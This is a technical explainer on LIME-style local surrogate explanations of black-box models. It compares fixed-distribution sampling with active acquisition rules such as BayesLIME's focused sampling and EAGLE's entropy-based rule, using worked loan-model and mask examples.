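# Active sampling versus fixed-distribution sampling for local surrogate explanations of black-box models

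## What is a local surrogate explanation, and why does the choice of perturbations matter?

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that people can read and that imitates a complicated model around a single input. Such explanations are needed because many machine-learning models are in practice black boxes. Anyone with access can submit an input and receive an output, but the inner workings are secret or too large to follow. A bank's loan model, for example, might add up the votes of several hundred decision trees, and a printout of the trees would not help a rejected applicant. A local surrogate describes only how the output changes when this one applicant's details change a little.

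*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants. To explain the prediction for an input, the *instance* x₀, LIME makes altered copies of it, the *perturbations*, each written z. It runs the black box on each copy and records the output f(z); each run is one *query*. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the recorded outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the instance. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

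The method works on any model because it needs only the black box's outputs on the perturbed inputs. Those outputs are also the surrogate's only information about the black box, so the choice of perturbations matters a great deal. Two sets of perturbations can produce quite different explanations of the same model.

### Numbers and masks

For numerical tabular data, z can hold the feature values themselves, such as income, debt and age. The explainer normally standardises them first, so that one unit means one standard deviation for every feature. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *bLIMEy* that the coefficients can't be compared without a common scale.

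Text and images call for on/off masks. Here z is a list of ones and zeros, one entry for each word of a text or for each *super-pixel* of an image, meaning a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. A one keeps the word or patch. A zero deletes the word, or paints the patch over with a flat colour. The instance itself is the mask with every entry at one, and the explainer turns each mask back into a real text or image before it queries the black box. A photograph cut into 50 super-pixels has 2⁵⁰ possible masks, about a million billion, so any affordable set of queries covers a vanishing share of them. (LIME's standard software uses masks for tables too. It cuts each numerical feature into bins, and a one means "in the same bin as the instance".)

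The representation limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that no list of present and absent patches can explain, no matter how many times the model is queried.

### The objective and its solution

LIME looks for the coefficients φ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − φᵀz)²

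The sum runs over all the perturbations queried. The vector φ has one coefficient per feature, and the surrogate's prediction at z is φᵀz, the sum of each coefficient times its feature value. The formula squares the bracket, which is the surrogate's error at z. In practice the surrogate also has an intercept, a constant term. One can include it by giving every z an extra entry fixed at one, or avoid needing it by measuring inputs and outputs as differences from some centre.

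The weight π(z) is the *locality kernel*. A common form is π(z) = exp(−D(x₀, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel's width. The weight is one at the instance x₀ and falls towards zero as z moves away. For images, LIME's default weight depends only on how many super-pixels are off. By the formula in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the weight is about 0.98 when a tenth of them are off and about 0.50 when half are. The width sets what counts as "local", and no single value is safe for every case. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that changing one parameter of tabular LIME can make an important feature vanish from the explanation.

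Most implementations add a *ridge* penalty, λ‖φ‖², which discourages large coefficients. The best φ then has a closed form:

φ̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z is the matrix with one perturbation per row, W is the diagonal matrix of weights π(z), y is the list of the black box's outputs, and I is the identity matrix. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) uses this solution with λ = 1. Its active method relies on a Bayesian surrogate whose central estimate is the same φ̂.

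For a numerical feature, the coefficient is a local slope, so it can differ between instances. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, explained a model that uses medical records to predict the risk of death. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old patient and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. Where the black box is curved, the slope is an average. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that when the perturbations are normally distributed around the instance and not weighted further, the coefficients equal, on average, the mean gradient of the black box over that neighbourhood.

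A mask coefficient compares the model's output when a super-pixel is present with its output when the super-pixel is absent. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the kernel is very wide and each super-pixel is on half the time, the coefficient tends to the average output with that super-pixel on minus the average with it off. The coefficient can therefore be near zero for an important patch if the replacement colour looks much like the original.

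Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that when the black box is linear, LIME's default method gives coefficients proportional to the true ones and ignores features the black box does not use. But for models that divide the input space into blocks, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead.

### A loan model, worked by hand

Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a 0.60 probability of approval, and we want to explain this prediction using two features, income and debt. We measure each feature as a change from the applicant's own value, in standard deviations, and the output as a change from 0.60, so the surrogate passes through the applicant's own prediction and needs no intercept. Each perturbation's weight is 2 to the power of minus its squared distance from the applicant, which is the exponential kernel with σ² ≈ 1.44. The explainer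 queries perturbations A to D first, and E is added later.

| Perturbation | Income | Debt | Output f(z) | Change from 0.60 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0.64 | +0.04 | 1/2 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | +1 | 0.44 | −0.16 | 1/2 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.76 | +0.16 | 1/2 |
| E | +1 | +1 | 0.48 | −0.12 | 1/4 |

We first leave out the penalty (λ = 0). No perturbation among A to D changes both features at once, so ZᵀWZ has zeros off its diagonal. Its income entry is ½·1² + ½·(−1)² = 1, and its debt entry is also 1. The income entry of ZᵀWy is ½·(1)(0.04) + ½·(−1)(−0.40) = 0.22, and the debt entry is ½·(1)(−0.16) + ½·(−1)(0.16) = −0.16. Dividing each by its diagonal entry of 1 gives coefficients of 0.22 for income and −0.16 for debt. Income ranks as the more important feature because its coefficient is larger in absolute value.

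Now put E in the place of B. E changes both features, so the two coefficients have to satisfy a pair of equations:

0.75 φ₁ + 0.25 φ₂ = −0.01

0.25 φ₁ + 1.25 φ₂ = −0.19

The coefficients are now 0.04 for income and −0.16 for debt. Income's coefficient is less than a fifth of its former size, and debt now ranks first, even though the black box, the applicant and the fitting method are unchanged.

The cause is a sharp drop in the loan model's output when this applicant's income falls. Extra income raises the probability by 4 points, while losing the same amount lowers it by 40. With B in the set, the surrogate averages the two effects to 22 points, which is wrong in both directions. Without B, no query reaches the drop. The second surrogate reproduces all four of its outputs exactly, so its fit gives no sign that the drop is missing.

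With λ = 1, the coefficients shrink severely, the first pair to 0.11 and −0.08 and the second to about 0.006 and −0.085. The penalty is arguably unnecessary here. Visani and colleagues observe that the recorded outputs are the black box's exact values, with no measurement noise to correct for, and that the penalty dominates when the weights are small. Garreau and Mardaoui treat the penalty as negligible at LIME's usual settings for images, around 1,000 queries and 100 super-pixels. But it can matter a lot with only a few queries, which is when a careful choice of perturbations should help most.

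### Fidelity, stability and query cost

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box near the instance. Measuring it requires choosing which inputs count as near. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines the loss as the expected value of (g(X) − f(X))², where g is the surrogate, f is the black box, and X is drawn from a stated evaluation distribution, which can differ from the distribution of perturbations used to fit g. In the loan example, the choice of evaluation distribution changes which surrogate scores better. If the test cases are a rise and a fall in income, equally likely, the first surrogate is off by 0.18 each time and has a mean squared error of 0.032, while the second has a mean squared error of 0.065. If the only test case is a rise, the second surrogate has no error and the first still has 0.032.

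Averaging the error over a wide neighbourhood can also make a surrogate look more accurate than it is near the instance. In one of Burger's experiments, with 50 instances near the decision boundary of a small neural network, the squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the instance, where only 4.3% of the test points fell. Fidelity measures only how closely a surrogate matches the model, so a surrogate that accurately copies a bad loan model has high fidelity.

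*Stability* is how similar the explanations are when the same procedure runs repeatedly on the same instance. Slack and colleagues call this "consistency" and reserve "stability" for robustness to tiny changes in the instance. *ABLE* (2025), a paper on another local method, uses "stability" for both. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity of the top features from two runs, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

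*Query cost* is the number of times the explainer runs the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 queries, but about ten minutes per prediction for Inception, a large image classifier of the time. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, add that explaining every prediction with 5,000 queries means running the model about 5,000 times as often. They also note that many of those queries land so far from the instance that their weight is almost zero; each still requires a full run of the model but adds almost nothing to the explanation.

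Stability is not evidence of fidelity. An explainer that always queries A, C, D and E will report 0.04 for income every time, and one that ignores the black box and prints "income: 0.5" for every applicant is just as stable. *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) is a less extreme case. It replaces LIME's random perturbations with a fixed cluster of training records. Over ten runs on one instance, its selected features never varied, while LIME's lists differed by an average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard similarity) of 9% to 58%, depending on the dataset and model. The experiment did not measure fidelity, and Zafar and Khan concede that a small dataset may make the local fit less accurate.

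Improving one of the two properties can worsen the other. When Visani and colleagues widened the kernel on a one-feature test problem, the explanations became more stable but the linear fit became worse. A method can also improve one property and leave the other nearly unchanged. Burger drew a fresh set of perturbations from the same pool for 250 instances of an income-prediction model and found that the top feature changed in 8% of cases, while the average squared error on held-out records stayed at 0.0064. When Burger shuffled each feature's values independently, the top feature changed in 20% of cases and the error was almost the same, at 0.0066.

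### One surrogate, two ways of choosing

Sokol and colleagues divide a surrogate explainer into three separable parts: the representation, the sampling of perturbations, and the fitting of the simple model. The sampling can therefore be changed while the other two stay fixed. Stadler and colleagues did this on a toy problem with one feature. They used the same method to fit a weighted line to ten perturbations drawn at random and to ten placed by a rule from the statistical theory of experimental design. Over 100 runs at each of 11 instances, the rule lowered the average error at ten instances, by between almost nothing and about a fifth. It did clearly worse at the eleventh, which was on the edge of the data. Since only the perturbations differed, the difference in error comes from them.

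LIME draws each perturbation independently from a distribution fixed before the first query. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) instead generate a pool of candidates, score each by how much it should reduce the surrogate's remaining uncertainty, and query only the highest-scoring ones. In the loan example, a fixed-distribution explainer draws B or E by chance, while an active one has both in its pool before querying the bank's model and uses their scores to choose which to query.

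## How does sampling from a fixed distribution work, and where does it fail?

LIME's library has three samplers, for tables, images and text. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues describe one procedure, which randomly draws how many features to keep and then which ones. The library uses this procedure only for text. Its samplers for tables and images work differently, which affects how local the explanations are.

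### Tables

Garreau and von Luxburg set out the default procedure for numerical features:

1. Cut each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the records.
2. For each perturbation and each feature, pick one of the four bins at random.
3. Draw a value inside that bin from a bell curve with the bin's own mean and variance, cut off at the bin's edges.
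4. Query the black box on the resulting values.
5. For the surrogate, convert the values to a mask with a one for each feature in the instance's bin.

Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's tabular module, samples bins according to their frequency in the training data. For quartile bins, this is nearly the same as sampling them uniformly. The code generates 5,000 samples by default, including the original instance, which is always in the first row.

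The instance isn't used until the last step. A rich loan applicant and a poor one get perturbations from the same distribution, which resembles the bank's customers in general. With ten features, a perturbation falls in the same bins as the applicant on 2.5 of them on average. Only about two of the 5,000 perturbations match on eight or more.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also describes these samples as more global than local, and adds that the kernel counterbalances this. The effect is mild at the default kernel width, which is 0.75√d for d features. The squared distance is the number of features that fall outside the instance's bins, so a sample has weight 1 when every feature is in its bin, 0.51 when three quarters are outside, and 0.41 when all are.

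Binning also adds noise. An applicant's income can change within its bin while the surrogate still records a one, so two perturbations with the same mask can get different outputs. If users switch binning off, the library draws each feature from a normal distribution, but according to LIME's API reference, it centres that distribution on the mean of the training data unless the user chooses to centre it on the instance.

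### Images and text

For images, the LIME code, as copied on uithub, gives each super-pixel an independent 50% chance of being kept and otherwise paints it over with its own average colour. In a photograph cut into 50 super-pixels, 97% of samples have between 18 and 32 painted over. The chance of a sample with five or fewer painted over is about two in a billion, so the default 1,000 queries will in practice never include a lightly edited copy of the photograph.

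The text sampler does much better here. It first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely, so in a text of 50 different words, a tenth of the perturbed texts lose five or fewer words.

| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sampler draws | A bin for each feature, then a value in it | A coin toss for each super-pixel | A number of words to delete, then which words |
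| Default number of perturbations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance between masks | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine × 100 |
| Kernel width | 0.75√d | 0.25 | 25 |
| Weight when half the features change | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between a mask and the all-ones mask. In all three cases the code uses the kernel exp(−D²/2σ²), the square root of the one in the original paper, so the weights fall more slowly with distance than under the published formula. The code also fits the surrogate with a ridge penalty of λ = 1, whereas the published method selects a few features first and then uses ordinary least squares.

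### Why do repeated runs differ?

A second run of the explainer draws different perturbations, so the coefficients change. Suppose an explainer changes only the loan applicant's income, moving it up or down by one unit with equal probability. Each rise implies a coefficient of 0.04 and each fall implies 0.40, and the fitted coefficient is the average over N draws. It has a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.18/√N, which is 0.018 with 100 queries and 0.009 with 400. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many queries. With only four queries, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them are rises and the fitted coefficient is 0.04.

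The spread here comes entirely from the kink in the black box. If a fall in income cost this applicant exactly what a rise gained, every draw would imply the same coefficient and all runs would agree. The standard large-sample result for weighted least squares says the same in general. When the penalty is negligible, the covariance of the coefficients is approximately

(1/N) · A⁻¹BA⁻¹, with A = E[π(z) zzᵀ] and B = E[π(z)² r(z)² zzᵀ]

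where r(z) is the error, at z, of the surrogate that unlimited draws would produce. If that surrogate fits perfectly, r is zero everywhere and so is the variance.

Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound with the same dependence on N. For normally distributed perturbations, the number of queries that guarantees coefficients within ε of their limit grows as 1/ε². In their experiments, far fewer queries were enough.

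When a model is slow, variation between runs can be hard to avoid. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained an image classifier's prediction for a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. A 20-second limit allowed about 100 queries, and three runs of LIME with that many queries highlighted noticeably different parts of the picture.

### How many of the queries count?

Unequal weights can make the spread much worse. A standard measure of this effect is the *effective sample size*, (Σπ)²/Σπ², which equals N when all the weights are the same. If one perturbation has a weight of 1 and three others have 0.01 each, the effective sample size is 1.03²/1.0003, or about 1.06, so the four queries are about as useful as one.

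The next table applies the formula to coin-toss masks on an image with 20 super-pixels, leaving out the sample's first row, which is the unaltered instance. The table's first line uses the library's cosine distance. The other lines use the kernel that *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses, exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of super-pixels that are off.

| Kernel | Weight, one off | Weight, ten off | Effective draws per 1,000, in the long run |
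|---|---|---|---|
| Library default | 0.99 | 0.50 | 890 |
| exp(−k/σ²), σ = 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 990 |
| exp(−k/σ²), σ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 21 |
| exp(−k/σ²), σ = 0.25 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.001 |

At σ = 0.25, only masks with every super-pixel on get meaningful weight. Such masks occur about once in a million draws, and even then they only reproduce the original instance.

With the library's default settings, nearly all of LIME's queries contribute to the fit, and nearly all of them are far from the instance. For the ten-feature table, the effective sample size is about 4,900 out of 5,000. The common complaint that LIME gives distant perturbations almost no weight therefore applies to narrow kernels, not to these defaults. A user can narrow the kernel to get a more local explanation, but the sampling distribution stays the same, so most perturbations are still distant and the coefficients depend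 almost entirely on the few nearby ones.

### GLIME: sampling in proportion to the kernel

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to this narrow-kernel case, particularly to the effect of the ridge penalty there. For a single feature with no intercept, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by S/(S + λ), where S is the weighted sum of z². If the weights are so small that S = 0.001, a penalty of λ = 1 shrinks the coefficient about a thousandfold. With many features, all the coefficients end up near zero, and their ranking depends on which perturbations happened to land closest to the instance being explained.

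Their experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs fit this account. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, with 2,048 queries, LIME's R² (the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces) was close to zero, as it would be for a surrogate that predicts nearly the same value everywhere. But removing the penalty made LIME only a little more stable. With nearly all the weights at zero, the regression has too few usable rows to determine the coefficients, with or without the penalty. Removing the kernel helped more at these widths.

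I would not carry the diagnosis over to the library as it stands.

The analysis measures distance by counting missing super-pixels, so a mask that removes 10 of 20 super-pixels gets a weight of 10⁻⁷⁰. With the library's cosine distance, the same mask gets a weight of 0.50.

GLIME fixes this by building the kernel into the sampling distribution. LIME draws masks from a distribution P and weights them by π, whereas GLIME draws them with probability proportional to π(z)P(z) and weights them all equally. This is easy when P sets each super-pixel by a fair coin toss, because GLIME can then keep each one on independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At σ = 1 that probability is 0.73, so about five of 20 super-pixels are off in a typical mask. With 1,000 queries, GLIME has an effective sample size of 1,000, compared with 21 for LIME. As the number of queries grows, the two methods converge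 on the same coefficients.

Better sampling can't make up for a width that is too narrow. At σ = 0.25, the formula turns a given super-pixel off about once in nine million draws, so 1,000 queries on an image with 20 super-pixels would almost certainly all be the unaltered photograph. The results would be perfectly stable but would contain no information about which super-pixel matters. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations at this width with 200 to 400 queries, but by this arithmetic that stability is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

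They also prove how many queries are enough to bring the coefficients within ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ. Up to a constant factor, the numbers are:

- LIME: ε⁻² · d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ)
- GLIME: ε⁻² · d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

The factor 2^(8d), about 10⁴⁸ for 20 super-pixels, appears only in LIME's bound, and Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more queries than GLIME. The theorems don't establish this, because each gives only a sufficient number of queries, and far fewer might be enough. GLIME's bound is also hardly practical at narrow widths, since e^(4/σ²) is about 10²⁸ at σ = 0.25.

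A second version of GLIME adds normally distributed noise to the instance instead of using masks, so it does not depend on a replacement colour. With masks, each patch of the photograph is either kept or painted over, so the surrogate only captures changes towards the replacement colour. Noise changes the instance in all directions, but the coefficients then describe the effect of small changes in value rather than the presence or absence of a patch.

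### DLIME and ALIME: using the training data

Zafar and Khan's DLIME removes the randomness. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, finds the cluster nearest to the instance, and fits the surrogate to the black box's outputs on that cluster's records. It can't make more queries than the cluster has records, and it needs the training data, which an outsider querying a bank's model won't have.

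Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) also object in *ALIME* that a black box may have memorised its training records. Its outputs on those records would then be a poor guide to its outputs on new inputs, and the instance being explained is usually a new input.

Shankaranarayana and Runje's method, ALIME, keeps synthetic perturbations but measures distance differently. It draws a large set of points from a normal distribution once, in advance. It also trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short code and then reconstructs it. To explain an instance, ALIME takes the points whose codes are closest to the instance's code, weights them by that distance, and fits a linear surrogate. The codes are meant to reflect the structure of real data better than raw feature values do. Shankaranarayana and Runje report a closer fit and steadier coefficients than LIME's on three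 small medical datasets, although they tested steadiness on only one instance from each.

ALIME slightly resembles active sampling because it selects points from a pool, but it ranks them only by how near they are to the instance being explained. A tenth point almost identical to nine already chosen therefore ranks as high as they do, even though it would add almost no information.

### S-LIME and BayLIME: leaving the sampler alone

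S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, draws every perturbation from the same distribution but uses the black box's outputs to decide when to stop. According to Tan and colleagues, it uses hypothesis tests to determine how many perturbations are needed for a stable explanation, which takes substantial computing time.

The loan example shows why this can take many queries. Income's coefficient is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.18/√N after N income queries. Debt's is −0.16 with no error, because the model responds equally to a rise and a fall in debt. The coefficients differ in size by 0.06, and it takes 36 income queries for that gap to equal two standard errors. If debt's coefficient were −0.21, it would take 1,296. Near-ties therefore use most of the queries, though their order arguably matters least.

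BayLIME puts a prior on the coefficients, a starting belief about their values. (It is easily confused with BayesLIME, the method of Slack and colleagues, which does change the sampling.) Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the prior from explanations of similar instances, from other explanation methods, or from tests of the model. The perturbations are LIME's own. With a prior mean μ₀ of precision λ, and a precision α for the outputs, the estimate is

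μ = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + αZᵀWy)

This is a weighted average of the prior and LIME's unpenalised estimate, and the weight on the data grows with the number of queries. If μ₀ is zero, it reduces to the ridge solution with a penalty of λ/α.

Suppose two runs estimate income's coefficient as 0.26 and 0.18, and a prior of 0.10 gets as much weight as the data. The blended estimates are 0.18 and 0.14, half as far apart. Any other prior with the same weight, even a badly wrong one, would also have halved the gap, because the prior is the same in every run. A good prior does add information, but greater consistency between runs doesn't show that the prior was good.

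### What are independent draws good for?

Fixed-distribution sampling lets the explainer send all perturbations to the model at once, because the choice of each one doesn't depend on the model's output for the others. The tabular code passes its 5,000 rows to the model in a single call, and a model on parallel hardware can process such a batch much faster than 5,000 separate requests.

Because the draws are independent, the standard error is also simple to estimate from a single run. In the income example, it is the standard deviation of the implied coefficients divided by √N. This works badly for very small samples. If a sample has four draws and all are rises, each implies a coefficient of 0.04, so the estimated error is zero.

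The third advantage is a well-defined target. Garreau and von Luxburg derived an explicit formula for the coefficients that tabular LIME approaches as the number of perturbations grows, assuming a negligible penalty. Because the formula is linear in the black box, the limiting explanation of a random forest is the average of its trees' limiting explanations. Since the distribution of perturbations doesn't depend on the surrogate, an analyst can also fit a small decision tree to the same recorded outputs and compare it fairly with the linear model.

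The formula also shows that the default target depends on the instance only through the bins its features fall in. Two applicants with the same bins therefore have the same limiting explanation, while an applicant just across a bin boundary can have a completely different one. Extra queries bring the coefficients closer to this target, but they can't make the target more local.

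## How does an acquisition rule choose the next perturbation?

An acquisition rule scores candidate perturbations before the explainer has queried them, so it needs a measure of what the surrogate still leaves uncertain. Ordinary least squares gives coefficients but no such measure. BayesLIME and EAGLE both get one from Bayesian linear regression, which starts with a probability distribution over the coefficients and narrows it as outputs come in. (UnRAvEL, a third active method, uses a more flexible model called a Gaussian process.)

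### The Bayesian linear surrogate

Slack and colleagues model the black box's output at a perturbation as

f(z) = φᵀz + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

The term ε is the gap between the black box and the linear surrogate at z. The model treats this gap as normally distributed noise, with a variance that grows as the weight falls. A perturbation with a weight of ¼ has four times the noise variance of the instance itself, so its output pulls less on the coefficients. (Here σ² is the scale of the noise. It has nothing to do with the kernel width, which earlier formulas also write as σ.)

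Before any query, each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ². The noise scale has its own prior, a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, which Slack and colleagues make so weak that it hardly matters. With these priors the posterior has a closed form. For a given σ², the coefficients are normally distributed with mean φ̂ and covariance σ²V, where

V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀWy

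The mean φ̂ is LIME's ridge solution with λ = 1, so the new part is the matrix V. Its diagonal entries show how uncertain each coefficient is, and its other entries show how the errors in two coefficients vary together. For any perturbation z, zᵀVz is the variance of the surrogate's prediction φᵀz, in units of σ². Both BayesLIME and EAGLE base their scores on this variance.

The explainer estimates σ² from how badly the surrogate fits:

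s² = (1/N) · [Σ π(z)(f(z) − φ̂ᵀz)² + φ̂ᵀφ̂]

In the loan example, perturbations A to D give ZᵀWZ = I, so V is ½I and the coefficients are the earlier ridge values, 0.11 and −0.08. The formula gives s² ≈ 0.017. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability under the model, runs from −0.15 to 0.37 for income and from −0.34 to 0.18 for debt. Four queries aren't enough to tell which feature matters more, and the coefficients alone don't show this.

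Slack and colleagues tested such intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the coefficients estimated from 10,000. BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained those coefficients between 91% and 97% of the time across two tabular datasets and 11 image classes. Because the test compares the intervals with the surrogate's own long-run coefficients, it shows that the intervals capture the variation from random sampling, but it can't show that a linear surrogate approximates the black box well.

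### Focused sampling

BayesLIME's active procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a small number S of seed perturbations, query the black box on them, and fit the surrogate.
2. Draw a pool of A candidates without querying them.
3. Compute the predictive variance of each candidate.
4. Turn the variances into probabilities and draw a batch of B candidates.
5. Query the black box on the batch, refit the surrogate to everything queried so far, and return to step 2.

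The loop ends when the credible intervals are narrow enough or the query budget runs out. Drawing and scoring candidates takes only matrix arithmetic, so the pool can be much larger than the batch.

The predictive variance is

var(z) = (zᵀVz + 1) · s² · N/(N − 2)

The term zᵀVz represents uncertainty about the coefficients, and the 1 represents noise in the output. The factor N/(N − 2) appears because the explainer has to estimate σ², which makes the predictive distribution a Student's t with N degrees of freedom instead of a normal. Within one round, s² and N are the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on zᵀVz.

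Suppose the explainer has queried A, C and D from the loan example and must choose between B (income down by one) and E (income and debt both up by one). It has moved income once and debt twice, so the diagonal entries of V are 2/3 for income and 1/2 for debt. For B, zᵀVz is 2/3. For E, it is 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, because E involves both uncertain coefficients. These three queries give an s² estimate of 0.0044 and predictive variances of 0.022 for B and 0.029 for E. Focused sampling therefore favours E, even though querying E would not reveal the sharp drop in the loan model's output.

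How strongly the procedure favours E depends on step 4, which uses a softmax to make each candidate's probability proportional to exp(var(z)/τ), where τ is a *temperature* the user sets. E is chosen over B 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.001, 66% at τ = 0.01, and 50.2% at τ = 1. A black box that outputs probabilities has small variances, so a temperature that looks harmless can make the choice almost uniformly random.

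As queries accumulate, zᵀVz shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N for every candidate, and so do the differences between candidates. With a fixed temperature, the softmax gets flatter, and focused sampling drifts back towards random draws from the pool.

### EAGLE's rule, derived

EAGLE uses the same surrogate and nearly the same loop, but its acquisition rule is based on how much one more query should reduce uncertainty about the coefficients. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which increases as a distribution spreads out. For a normal distribution with covariance σ²V, the entropy is ½ log|V|, where |V| is the determinant of V, plus terms that don't depend on which perturbation comes next.

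Chugh and colleagues define a candidate's score as the expected fall in this entropy. In general, one would have to average over all the outputs the black box might return. For a linear surrogate with a given σ² there is no need, because V contains the perturbations and their weights but not the outputs. The gain from querying z is simply

½ log|V| − ½ log|V⁺|

where V⁺ is the covariance matrix after the query. One more perturbation adds one term to ZᵀWZ, so

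(V⁺)⁻¹ = V⁻¹ + π(z) zzᵀ

The *matrix determinant lemma*, a standard identity, gives the determinant of a matrix after an addition of this kind:

|V⁻¹ + π(z) zzᵀ| = |V⁻¹| · (1 + π(z) zᵀVz)

Since the determinant of an inverse is one over the determinant, |V⁺| equals |V| divided by 1 + π(z) zᵀVz. Substituting this into the gain leaves

gain = ½ log(1 + π(z) zᵀVz)

The logarithm always rises with its argument, so the candidate with the largest gain is the one with the largest π(z) zᵀVz.

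σ² is actually unknown, so the entropy also depends on s², which future outputs will change. Chugh and colleagues treat the extra terms as constants. This is valid for ranking candidates because the change in those terms, averaged over the outputs that the surrogate predicts, is the same for every z.

Applied to the loan example after A, C and D, the two rules disagree:

| Candidate | Weight | zᵀVz (focused sampling) | π(z) zᵀVz (EAGLE) | Gain in nats |
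|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: income −1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.144 |
| E: income +1, debt +1 | 1/4 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.128 |
| A again: income +1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.144 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.) EAGLE's rule ranks B, the query that reveals the drop, above E because B is closer to the applicant, not because of the drop. In the last row, a second query at A scores exactly as well as B, even though it would return an output the explainer already has. The scores match because, in a linear surrogate without an intercept, a fall in income has the opposite effect of an equal rise, so reversing the sign of z leaves zᵀVz unchanged. Adding an intercept with the same prior breaks the tie, giving B a score of 0.71 and a repeat of A a score of 0.43.

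### What does the weight add?

The two rankings differ only in the factor π(z). Focused sampling uses the kernel only to weight outputs it already has. Chugh and colleagues object that its choice of new perturbations therefore ignores locality. The pool limits this problem, since focused sampling can only choose among candidates that the perturbation sampler has drawn.

When numerical features are measured as changes from the instance, moving a candidate r times as far in the same direction multiplies zᵀVz by r², so predictive variance in any direction is highest for the farthest candidate. With the kernel exp(−r²/width²), EAGLE's score is proportional to r² · exp(−r²/width²), which peaks at a distance of exactly one kernel width. As long as the surrogate has no intercept, this holds in every direction and for every V, so V affects only the direction of the next query, not its distance.

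The kernel width is therefore very important. Chugh and colleagues use LIME's default of 0.75√d. If their kernel has the same form as in LIME's library, which falls more slowly with distance, the best distance is 1.06√d. A random draw with unit variance in each feature typically lands about √d from the instance. At the default width, then, EAGLE's rule mainly improves the spread of directions and does not query much closer to the instance than ordinary normal sampling would.

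For masks, the weight moves queries towards the original image more noticeably. If an image has 20 super-pixels and the explainer has queried only the unaltered image, predictive variance is highest for masks that keep 10 or 11 super-pixels. With the library's default kernel, EAGLE's score is highest for masks that keep 14.

### Three on/off features

In a smaller example, an instance has three features that the explainer can switch on or off, so the instance is the mask 111. Before any query, V = I, so zᵀVz is the number of features that are on. The mask 111 has weight 1 and scores 3. A mask with one feature off has two on and a weight below 1, so it scores less than 2. The first pick under either rule is therefore the instance itself.

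This result depends on how the features are coded. In a mask, the instance is all ones, which makes it the longest possible vector. When features are changes from the instance, as in the loan example, the instance is all zeros and scores zero, so neither rule would rank it first.

Querying 111 gives the sum of the three coefficients but no information about how that sum divides among them. In the new V, the diagonal entries are ¾ and the others are −¼. The negative entries mean that if one coefficient is larger than expected, the others are probably smaller. The next table gives scores for the second query under two kernels, one that multiplies the weight by 0.8 for each missing feature and one that multiplies it by 0.6.

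| Mask | zᵀVz | EAGLE's score, factor 0.8 | EAGLE's score, factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the wider kernel, EAGLE's rule next picks a mask with one feature off. If it picks 110, the scores for 101 and 011 stay at 0.80, while 110 drops to 0.44 and 111 to 0.64, so the following two picks are 101 and 011. The first four queries then cover the full instance and the removal of each feature, which is about what a careful person would have chosen.

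With the narrower kernel, 111 has the highest score, so the rule queries the instance a second time. The predictive variance rule chooses a mask away from the instance with both kernels, because it ranks the masks by the zᵀVz column.

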